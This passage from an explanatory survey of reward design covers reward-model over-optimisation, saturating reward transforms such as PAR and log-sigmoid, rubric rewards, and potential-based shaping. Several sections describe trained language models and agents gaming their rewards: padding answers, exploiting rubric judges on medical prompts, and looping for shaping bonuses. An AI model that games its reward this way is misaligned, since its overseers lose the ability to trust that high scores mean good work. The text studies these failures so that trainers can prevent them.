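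A reward can also ignore the last steps of a task. If a test checks only that a program runs, an agent that deletes its temporary files earns no more than one that leaves them behind. This reward is saturated in the same way as the one in the capped corridor. The agent skips the clean-up because training never favoured it. If the test also checked for leftover files, an agent that deleted them would earn more.

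The text an agent can read while working, called its context window, can affect when it stops, even if its weights don't change. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a source that kept failing and told them how many actions they had. With a budget of 8 actions, they typically answered on the eighth, and with 16, on the sixteenth. With the larger budget, they made about twice as many calls to the failing source but succeeded no more often. A displayed score might also affect when an agent stops, though it shows what the agent has already earned rather than limiting what it can still do.

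The software around a model can have a similar effect. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult web searches in Chinese. With a standard agent program, accuracy levelled off at 30.7% once the budget passed 30 tool calls. With a program that tracked the budget and checked answers, accuracy reached 37.4% at a budget of 200. Both programs used the same model weights, so the weights alone can't explain why the standard agent left budget unused.

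Agents can also continue for too long. *BAGEN* (2026) found that they stayed too optimistic about runs that were going to fail. Stopping a run as soon as the model itself predicted failure cut the tokens used on failed runs by 28% to 64%, but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

None of these studies isolates reward saturation as a cause of early stopping. They examine finished models or change the instructions, budget or software, but none compares agents whose training differed only in how saturated the reward was. A trainer could make that comparison by saving a copy of an agent when nearly all its groups become saturated, then training the agent further on the same tasks without a length penalty, KL penalty or entropy bonus. If the agent stopped sooner on unfinished tasks after the extra training, the trainer would still have to rule out sampling noise and loss of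 plasticity.

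## Reward curves that flatten on purpose

A reward model trained on preference pairs has no maximum score. Trainers often set one, or transform the scores so that each further point adds less to the reward. They do this because a learned score is usually least reliable where it is highest, and because very large rewards disrupt the value estimates that many training algorithms use.

### Over-optimising a learned score

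Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a learned reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preference labels, then optimised language models against those proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

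They described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(α − β·log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the trainer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when the distance from the starting policy, d, is 2, and falls back to zero when d = 4. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It only made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping training early would.

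Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the trainer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, even if K is large. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the starting policy adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. The rule fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, with R² between 97% and 99%.

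Errors in the highest scores do the most damage because training concentrates the policy on the answers that receive them. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy weights each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If scores start out spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of answers makes up 63% of that policy's output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Chasing the Tail* how reversing the ranking of only the best answers affects the win rate. It looked acceptable while the policy stayed near its starting point, then collapsed as the policy moved away.

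### Large rewards and the value estimate

Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a separate value network. This network learns from squared errors, so a prediction off by 20 counts 400 times as much as one off by 1. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest that large rewards make returns vary too much for the network to fit, so the advantages become unreliable and the policy updates too aggressive. In their PPO runs, the value network's loss was much steadier when the reward was bounded.

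They also prove that if every per-step reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is a million, so the proof guarantees little. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit of 0.25 if the trainer assigns a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each answer and we ignore the KL penalty.

### Four ways to bend a score

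In the formulas below, r is the reward model's score. The running mean and standard deviation of the scores are μ and s.

| Method | Reward used in training |
|---|---|
| Clipping | r, cut off below μ − s and above μ + s |
| Min-max scaling | (r − lowest score so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far) |
| Log-sigmoid | log sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is a good score for that prompt |
| Preference As Reward (PAR) | sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting model |

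Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive the log-sigmoid in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and they want the policy to favour answers in proportion to their probability of being good. Under a KL penalty, the reward that produces this policy is the logarithm of that probability. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the probability is sigmoid(r − r_ref), which gives the formula in the table.

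Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while training on log-sigmoid scores multiplies them by 1.01. People would barely notice the difference, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

The transform also favours consistency. One policy might always score 1 point above the reference, while another scores 3 below it half the time and 7 above it the other half. The second has the higher average raw score, 2 against 1, but its average log-sigmoid reward is lower, −1.52 against −0.31. Wang and colleagues saw this effect in trained models, which gave fewer answers with very low or very high scores. The models also relied less on tricks that earned too high a score from the reward model, such as using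 lists or telling users to consult a professional.

The position of the reference matters as much as the shape of the curve. If the reference is too low, the reward flattens while the answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the transform has almost no effect. For helpfulness, the researchers used the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on each prompt. Using the same reference for every prompt worked worse than using no transform.

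PAR omits the logarithm. Its reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the new answer is better than a reference answer from the starting model. The reward curve's slope is 0.25 at the reference, 0.045 at 3 points above it and 0.007 at 5 points above. The log-sigmoid has almost the same slopes at 3 and 5 points above its own reference. The curves differ most for bad answers. At 3 points below their references, PAR's slope is 0.045 and the log-sigmoid's is 0.95, so training with the log-sigmoid puts much more weight on improving the worst answers.

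A reward curve that flattens above the reference lets a weak KL penalty restrain the policy. Fu and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.005. With PAR, the ideal policy at that strength would raise the odds of an answer 8 points above the reference, relative to one 5 points above it, by a factor of about 3.6. With raw scores, the factor would be e^600, and the policy would almost never write the lower-scoring answer. PAR still ranks the two answers in the same order, whereas a hard cap would give them equal rewards, as it does for cells 3, 4 and 5 in the capped corridor.

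### Results with Preference As Reward

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. They then used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to judge each trained model's answers to AlpacaEval 2.0 against the starting model's. The win rates below come from the current revision of the study and are corrected for answer length.

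| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | Answer length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Training on raw scores ruined the model. In a similar run on other data, a user asked the model to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and it praised the beaches and resorts at length without comparing prices.

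Clipping did no better, probably because its limits follow the running mean of the policy's scores, so the upper limit rises as the scores do. A fixed ceiling reduced the damage, and lower ceilings reduced it more. The log-sigmoid did far better than raw scores, as Wang and colleagues had also found at every distance from the starting model, but the model trained with it still ended slightly below the starting model, possibly because the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. An answer 10 points below the reference earns about −10, so the log-sigmoid may not have stabilised the value network as well as PAR did.

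Fu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid that rises late, sigmoid(3·(r − r_ref − 3)). Its slope is 0.0004 at the reference reward, where the policy starts, and 0.75 3 points above it. The policy learned slowly at first, then began to exploit the reward model once it reached the steep part. PAR's slope is instead steepest at the start of training, when the scores are most trustworthy.

The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates how much PAR improves the best model a trainer could get, because it compares models at the end of the run, long after the one trained on raw scores had started to deteriorate. The researchers acknowledge that PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the trainer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. When the researchers continued training for a second pass, the win rate under min-max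 scaling declined, while PAR's stayed high.

PAR also helps the trainer decide when to stop. In these experiments, the training reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so the trainer could stop at the plateau without repeatedly running outside benchmarks.

PAR made less difference under GRPO than under PPO. On a second dataset, PPO with raw scores eventually lowered the win rate of three of the four base models, and PAR prevented this. With GRPO, both Gemma models stayed fairly stable under either reward. The win rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better, at 84% against 81% with PAR.

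The researchers attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a value network. Another reason is probably that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Two answers that score 4 and 5 points above the reference get PAR rewards that differ by only 0.011. In a group of two, GRPO would still give them advantages of −1 and +1, as it would with raw scores.

### Paying more near the ceiling

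ECHO, a training method from January 2026, bends the reward in the opposite direction. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train two language models together. One is the policy, which attempts a task, and the other is a critic, which writes advice about the attempt. The policy tries again with that advice, and the critic's reward depends on how much the score improves. If the score was s₀ before the advice and s₁ after it, the critic earns

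gain = ln( (1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1) )

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. This is meant to keep the critic looking for small mistakes in nearly perfect attempts. The policy itself trains on the ordinary scores.

The researchers tested the method in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and SciWorld, a simulator of science experiments. In the middle row for each model, the critic's reward was the plain difference s₁ − s₀ instead.

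| Model and method | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 79.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, ECHO with plain difference | 86.69 | 78.55 |
| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.03 | 82.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO without a critic | 83.55 | 81.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO with plain difference | 86.78 | 83.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 89.97 | 85.63 |

The logarithmic gain added between 2.0 and 4.3 points. Li and colleagues argue that it helps more in WebShop because agents there get closer to the maximum. The 7B model did gain more in WebShop, but the 4B model gained more in SciWorld.

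The explanation also has to account for GRPO, which trains the critic as well. The critic writes eight pieces of advice about the same first attempt, so s₀ is identical for all of them and drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The critic therefore doesn't get a larger update just because the first attempt was good. The logarithm's only remaining effect is to space the final scores unevenly. If three second attempts score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the plain difference gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The logarithm changes them to −1.11, −0.21 and +1.32, which gives advice that leads to a perfect score a larger advantage.

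### Saturating rubric scores

Tasks such as giving medical advice have no answer key, so trainers often use a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria that a language model judges one by one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

R = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, and the trainer limits R to between 0 and 1. An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults gets the maximum reward, however much better another answer could be. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when a rubric stopped distinguishing between a policy's answers, it was almost always because they all met every criterion. *RuACT* (2026) addresses this by judging such criteria in finer detail without changing their total weight.

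A weighted sum also lets easy points make up for a serious omission. Suppose a correct diagnosis is weighted 4 and six minor criteria are weighted 1 each. An answer with the wrong diagnosis and all six minor points earns 0.6, while one with the right diagnosis and one minor point earns 0.5.

Some trainers flatten each criterion's score before adding it to the total. One method replaces the judge's yes or no with the probability the judge gives to "yes". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) argues that this probability saturates too early, because confident judgements end up near 0 or 1 and the scores become almost as coarse as yes or no. The paper's alternative, Dual-Center Clipping, estimates a typical low and a typical high score from the current group of answers and flattens the scores only beyond those two points. Differences within the usual range still count, but one extreme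 score can't dominate the total.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) deals with serious omissions more directly, by giving no reward to an answer that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The other criteria count only if the answer passes this test. Summing log-sigmoid rewards has a similar but milder effect. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties with one that has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Both answers have the same total raw score, but the log-sigmoid favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8.

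If a rubric leaves out a criterion, no formula for combining its scores can make up for the omission. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges from the same class of models that weren't given the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%.

A reward with a maximum can still be over-optimised. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical rubrics. Its score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training reward averaged 98% between steps 400 and 600. A trainer who waited for the reward to stop rising could easily have ended training too late.

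### Flattening the top or repairing it

The case for flattening the top of a reward scale depends on whether higher scores there still mean better answers. Fu and colleagues compared PAR's preference probability with the win rate according to an outside judge. The two rose together until the probability reached about 0.8, and then the relationship weakened. PAR's slope there is still 0.16, almost two-thirds of its maximum, so it keeps rewarding higher scores after they have become less informative. A trainer could run the same check on any reward model and flatten the curve where the agreement ends.

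When an unreliable score can be repaired, repairing it is better than flattening it. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of very good answers and add criteria to the rubric that distinguished them. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base using the rubrics. On health questions, its win rate against a stronger model was 21.7% with the original rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined on several varied pairs of strong answers. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which may have inflated the gain, but the trained model's score on HealthBench, whose criteria come from medical experts, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

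ECHO's steep reward near the ceiling suits WebShop because the score there depends on whether the agent bought the right product with the right options at the right price, so an agent that misses the last few points has made a real mistake. The reward model in the main PAR experiment ranked only about 70% of test pairs correctly, so a similar bonus for its highest scores would mostly have rewarded its errors.

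## Reward shaping near a target state

An agent can also stop short of its target because the last stretch costs more than it earns. Suppose an agent pays c for every unit of distance it moves and, when it stops, receives a final reward of −d², where d is the distance left to the target. Moving a little closer improves the final reward at a rate of 2d per unit. Movement therefore pays only while 2d is greater than c, and the best policy stops at

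d = c/2

With c = 1, the agent stops half a unit short of the target. More training won't close this gap, because an agent that reaches the target gets less reward.

The same thing can happen in the corridor where every walk lasts ten steps and ends with a reward of 1 − (d/5)². If each move subtracts 0.05 from the total, going from cell 3 to cell 4 is worthwhile because it adds 0.12 to the final reward, but going from cell 4 to cell 5 adds only 0.04. An agent therefore earns slightly more in total by stopping in cell 4 (0.76) than by finishing in cell 5 (0.75).

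If the final reward is −d instead, each unit of progress adds 1 to the reward at any distance, so the agent goes all the way to the target if c is below 1 and doesn't move if c is above 1. A trainer who wants to keep the squared distance could add a bonus of more than c²/4 for reaching the target, which is enough to make the agent close the remaining gap. Another option is to subtract d² at every time step instead of once. If the agent stays where it stops for T steps, its best stopping distance is then c/(2T), ignoring the time it spends moving. With c = 1 and T = 50, that is 0.01 units from the target.

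### Bonuses for being near and for getting nearer

An agent that gets no reward until it reaches its goal may never find the goal by chance. Trainers therefore often use reward shaping, adding extra rewards to guide the agent. A badly chosen extra reward can give the agent more reward for staying away from the goal than for reaching it.

Suppose reaching cell 5 earns 1 and ends the episode, γ is 0.99, and the trainer adds a bonus b for every step the agent spends in cell 4. Waiting there forever is worth b/(1 − 0.99), or 100b, so any bonus above 0.01 per step makes waiting better than finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a similar case in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward function that added 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles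 and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. At γ = 0.99, such a bonus can be worth up to 2, twice the most that reaching the goal can earn.

Rewards for progress can also lead an agent to go in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Reward Shaping* (FF, 2021), a set of online study notes, they rewarded progress towards the goal but didn't penalise riding away from it, so the agent could get more reward by riding in a circle than by going to the goal.

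In the six-cell corridor, a bonus of 0.2 for each step to the right, with no penalty for stepping back, has the same effect. Pacing between cells 3 and 4 earns 0.2 every two steps, a discounted return of about 10 at γ = 0.99, while walking straight to the goal earns less than 2. A penalty of 0.2 for each step back cuts the return from pacing to about 0.1. It stays above zero because each bonus comes one step before the matching penalty, so the penalty is discounted slightly more.

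### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping faults to extra rewards that don't come from a potential. A potential Φ is a number that rates how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, potential-based shaping adds

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The factor γ removes the small profit that was left in the pacing example. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of T steps:

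[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The shaping terms form a telescoping sum, in which every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. The agent can't choose where it starts, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy and doesn't change which one is best. The reward in need-based agents is often a similar difference, between the drive before and after an action.

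The same cancellation applies from any later state. Both Q(s, a) and V(s) fall by Φ(s), so every action's advantage stays the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the trainer knows more about the task.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the original corridor with γ = 0.9, that gives cell 3 a potential of 0.9 and cell 4 a potential of 1. Moving right from cell 4 then earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, standing still earns −0.1, and moving left earns −0.19. An agent that follows the best policy receives zero reward at every step, but it has no reason to stop because any other action earns a negative reward.

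Shaping can speed up learning even if it leaves every advantage unchanged, because the agent's value estimates contain errors. Before an agent has reached the goal, its rewards are all zero, and if its value estimates also start at zero, so are its prediction errors. Shaping gives it a positive error for a step in the right direction and a negative one for a step back. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that an agent without shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning if its initial value estimates are based on the potential.

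Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the head start lasts only until the value network learns to subtract the potential from its estimates, at which point the shaping cancels out of the prediction error. If the agent still hasn't found the goal by then, its learning signal returns to zero.

### Payments for each step

Suppose the corridor has thirteen cells, so that the start is 12 steps from the goal. The potential is −distance/12 and γ is 0.99.

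| Distance from the goal | Step towards the goal | Stand still | Step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.0925 | +0.0100 | not possible |
| 6 | +0.0875 | +0.0050 | −0.0775 |
| 1 | +0.0833 | +0.0008 | −0.0817 |

Standing still earns a small shaping reward because discounting brings the next state's negative potential slightly closer to zero. This reward is largest at the start and almost zero near the goal, so the agent has little reason to hover there. Standing at the start forever earns a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as the shaping rewards for walking to the goal, so which is better depends on the task reward.

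A chart of undiscounted reward can be misleading here because it can make an idle agent appear to do better than one that reaches the goal. An agent that stands at the start for 324 steps collects 3.24, while one that walks to the goal collects about 1.06 in shaping rewards and at most 1 for the task.

### Why terminal states need zero potential

A terminal state is one that ends the episode, such as a goal or a deadly trap. If its potential isn't zero, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) remains in the sum of shaping rewards, so the total depends on where the episode ends.

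For example, suppose the potential is 1 − distance/12, the goal reward is 1, and there is no discounting. One policy always walks into a trap beside the goal. Another reaches the goal 40% of the time and otherwise falls into a trap 12 steps away. If terminal states keep their potentials, the first policy earns 0.92 from its final position and the second earns an average of 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8, so the agent does better by always falling into the trap beside the goal. If all terminal states have zero potential, the first policy earns nothing and the second earns 0.4.

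Researchers disagree about what potential the final state should have when an episode ends only because time runs out. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, require it to be zero, as it is for a terminal state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the state's ordinary potential because the agent hasn't reached a terminal state. With a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the discounted potential left over at the end is at most 4% of the largest potential.

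### Shaping in small grid worlds

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but an agent may still fail to learn it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with 160 training runs on two MiniGrid tasks, all using the same PPO settings. The agent had to cross a 9×9 grid through a single opening in a wall (SimpleCrossing) or in a line of lava that ended the episode on contact (LavaCrossing). The agent had no memory and saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 area around it.

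The researchers compared the task reward alone with the task reward plus shaping from one of two potentials. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. Both were −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. In other runs, they added a bonus for progress toward the goal but no penalty for moving away. The table shows the LavaCrossing results, with ten runs per row.

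| View and added reward | Average success over training | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, none | 56% | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| 7×7, straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| 7×7, shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| 7×7, progress bonus | 0% | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |
| 5×5, none | 44% | 71% | 2 | 18.7% |
| 5×5, straight-line potential | 45% | 71% | 1 | 58.2% |
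| 5×5, shortest-path potential | 79% | 89% | 0 | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views, although its advantage over the task reward alone was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests). The straight-line potential made no clear difference to success. Without shaping, agents soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the opening, and in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time, the agent had not crossed. The shortest-path potential leads the agent through that opening.

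The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths, partly because of the rule about terminal states. When potentials are negative and every terminal state has a potential of zero, stepping into lava gives a shaping reward of −Φ(s). Halfway along the route, that is about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. Both endings have the same discounted shaping total over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent whose value estimates are still poor learns from the large immediate reward. The researchers also tried a lower potential in cells beside the lava, which did not improve learning.

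All 20 runs with the progress bonus failed, ten on each task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. Stepping back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns a bonus of about 0.118. Repeating this indefinitely is worth about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal. These agents died less often than the others, probably because they were looping.

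In SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, all ten runs without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never did. Almost every training episode in those three runs lasted until the time limit. Their timed-out episodes earned 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, compared with 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal, so the reward for staying in place seemed to be the cause.

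To test this, the researchers added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the terminal state, which turned the bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the bonus alone can't explain the loops. The value network may have been unable to infer the potential from such a small view, or the reward rescaling may have interfered, but the researchers tested neither possibility. The comparison was also exploratory, with only ten runs per condition.

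Adding 1 to the potential also had a drawback near the target. In a 12-step corridor, the last step would earn the task reward minus 0.92, leaving very little immediate reward for reaching the goal. At 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs with the higher potential were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with three under the original potential.

### Distance rewards that trap agents at walls

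A reward based on straight-line distance can leave an agent stuck on the wrong side of a wall. Suppose the reward is the negative straight-line distance to the goal at the end of the episode. The agent is at a wall, and the goal is 2 units away through the wall but 10 units away by the open route. Going round would earn more, but the agent would first have to move away from the goal. Every small change to its route therefore makes its final distance worse, and it can settle at the wall.

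Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that in 2019 Trott, Zheng and colleagues found such traps in continuous mazes and in a bit-flipping task without walls. The reward in those experiments came mostly at the end of an episode and was not potential-based, so the traps may have come from how the trainers gave the reward as well as how they measured distance. A drone experiment by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) also did not use exact potential-based shaping. At 9 metres per second, no flights succeeded with a straight-line distance, while 43.75% succeeded with a shortest-path distance.

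A shortest-path potential requires a map of the obstacles during training. The trainer used this map to calculate the MiniGrid agent's rewards, but the agent never saw it. Straight-line distance is common because it is easier to obtain, but it points the agent in the wrong direction whenever the agent has to make a detour.

### Shifting and scaling the potential

An agent's starting value estimates affect how useful a potential is. Müller and Kudenko analysed Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action and usually takes the action with the highest one. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update after a non-terminal step raises an action's estimate only when

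task reward + F > (1 − γ)·Q₀

If the agent's initial estimates of action values are too high, taking even a good step lowers the estimate for that step, and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. If the initial estimates are too low, taking a bad step can raise its estimate, and the agent repeats it.

One proposed solution is to add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which changes the reward for every non-terminal step by b. Setting b to (1 − γ)·Q₀ minus the usual task reward per step, where Q₀ is the agent's starting value estimate, removes the mismatch between that estimate and the shaped reward. This was tested with three starting estimates and several shifts in a 25×25 grid with a reward only at the goal. The agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting estimate.

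Shifting can cause problems at the end of episodes. In a second version of the grid, each step had a task reward of −1 and γ was 0.95. With Q₀ = 0, the matching shift is b = 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. The agent therefore receives about 20 extra reward on the last step of any episode, even when the episode ends because time runs out. Some runs learned quickly, while others kept oscillating around a state where an earlier episode had run out of time. The same kind of shift worked more reliably with neural networks on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best results.

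Rescaling a potential cannot correct the mismatch. If the goal earns 1, other steps earn 0, and the estimates start at 0, the potential has to stay between 0 and 1. If it is below 0, ending the episode anywhere earns a positive reward, as in the lava experiment. If it is above 1, even the step into the goal earns a negative total reward.

Positive potentials have another weakness close to the goal. A small improvement δ in potential earns a negative shaping reward if

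δ < Φ(s)·(1 − γ)/γ

At a potential of 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a step must raise the potential by about 0.009 to earn a positive shaping reward. A robot that improves its potential by 0.005 per step would receive −0.004 each time. Standing still would give −0.009, so progress is still better than waiting, but a learner whose estimates start at zero would at first lower its estimate of the correct action. Müller and Kudenko address this by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the sign of the reward depends only on the size of the improvement. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.99, an improvement of about 0.003 on the original scale is enough for a positive reward at any potential.

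### Fading the shaping out

A trainer can also use a shaping reward that would change the best policy, then remove it before training ends. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called PIES, which multiplies the shaping rewards by a factor ζ that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. If C is 10,000, shaping is at half strength after 5,000 episodes and gone after 10,000.

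Once the shaping reward is gone, only the task reward counts, so circling for bonuses no longer increases the agent's reward. The agent still needs enough training time to replace any bad habits it learned. If it hasn't found the goal before the shaping ends, it has only the sparse reward that made shaping necessary.

Forbes and colleagues tested PIES and two potential-based methods from their earlier work on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The extra reward was a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. None of the three methods did better than the plain bonus, although the plain bonus doesn't guarantee the right policy. One of the potential-based methods lets the agent collect bonuses throughout an episode, then subtracts them all at the last step. The subtraction has to make up for discounting, so at γ = 0.99 a bonus of 1 earned 500 steps before the end would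 require subtracting about 150.

ADOPS, a new method from Forbes and colleagues, compares estimates of the task value and the bonus value, and changes the bonus only if the bonus would otherwise alter which action is best. They report that it did better than the plain novelty bonus on the same game. In practice, the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

A potential can also change during training without losing the guarantee, as long as the old and new potentials cancel in the sum. But researchers still don't know how the speed of these changes affects the stability of learning, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of such methods.

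### Potentials and rewards that models produce

An agent can use its own value estimates as its potential. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, multiply the current estimate of each state's value by a constant η and update the potential as the estimates improve. They prove that learning converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper limit of 0.005 at γ = 0.99. But in tests on 40 Atari games, an η of about 2 gave the best overall results, which is outside the proven range for any γ. For the game-by-game comparison, they chose the best of six nonzero settings of η for each game, which probably makes the method look better than it would with η fixed in advance.

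Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn a potential from pictures. A small vision-language model, which can process both images and text, compares two images of a robot and picks the one closer to a goal described in words. The researchers train a network on these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, as for a reward model, then set

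Φ(s) = 0.9 · sigmoid(score of s)

The sigmoid keeps the potential below 0.9, so reaching a goal worth 1 always gives a positive total reward. But it also flattens the potential near the goal. At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is about +0.018 for raising the score from 3 to 4, but about −0.005 for raising it from 5 to 6. Progress near the goal is therefore penalized, though standing still would be penalized slightly more.

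Across seven simulated robot tasks, the model's choices matched the true order of the images 48% to 75% of the time; always picking the same side would have scored 49.5%. Agents still learned faster than with the task reward alone, but only slightly faster on the two tasks where the model's accuracy was no better than chance. Adding a reward learned from such choices, but without the potential form, interfered with learning on three of the other five tasks. Each setting had only five runs.

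In a separate test on one task, the researchers controlled how many labels were correct. The agent eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong, though more slowly, as the theory predicts. Clear gains began when about 60% of the labels were correct.

The reward functions in the study by Wang and colleagues had no such protection. A language model wrote reward code that could add any bonus, and the researchers then gave it the results of short training runs to help it correct its mistakes. On the larger key-and-door task, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping, 58.3% with the first version of the code and 97.6% after revision. On a task that required crossing a gap in lava, even the revised code did worse than no shaping, with a success rate of 54.4% compared with 64.4%.

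Much of the gain from revision may come from better instructions, since the revision prompts included a list of common mistakes that the first prompt lacked. With the same instructions, the two versions showed no statistically significant difference in any of six comparisons (three language models on two tasks) after correction for multiple tests.

Their automatic check for reward loops raised a warning if the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded. This pattern fits the agent that walked in circles, but it also fits an agent making real progress that has not yet reached the goal. On another key-and-door task, average success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers turned the check off, though each figure came from only three runs.

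## Rewards that depend on an internal need

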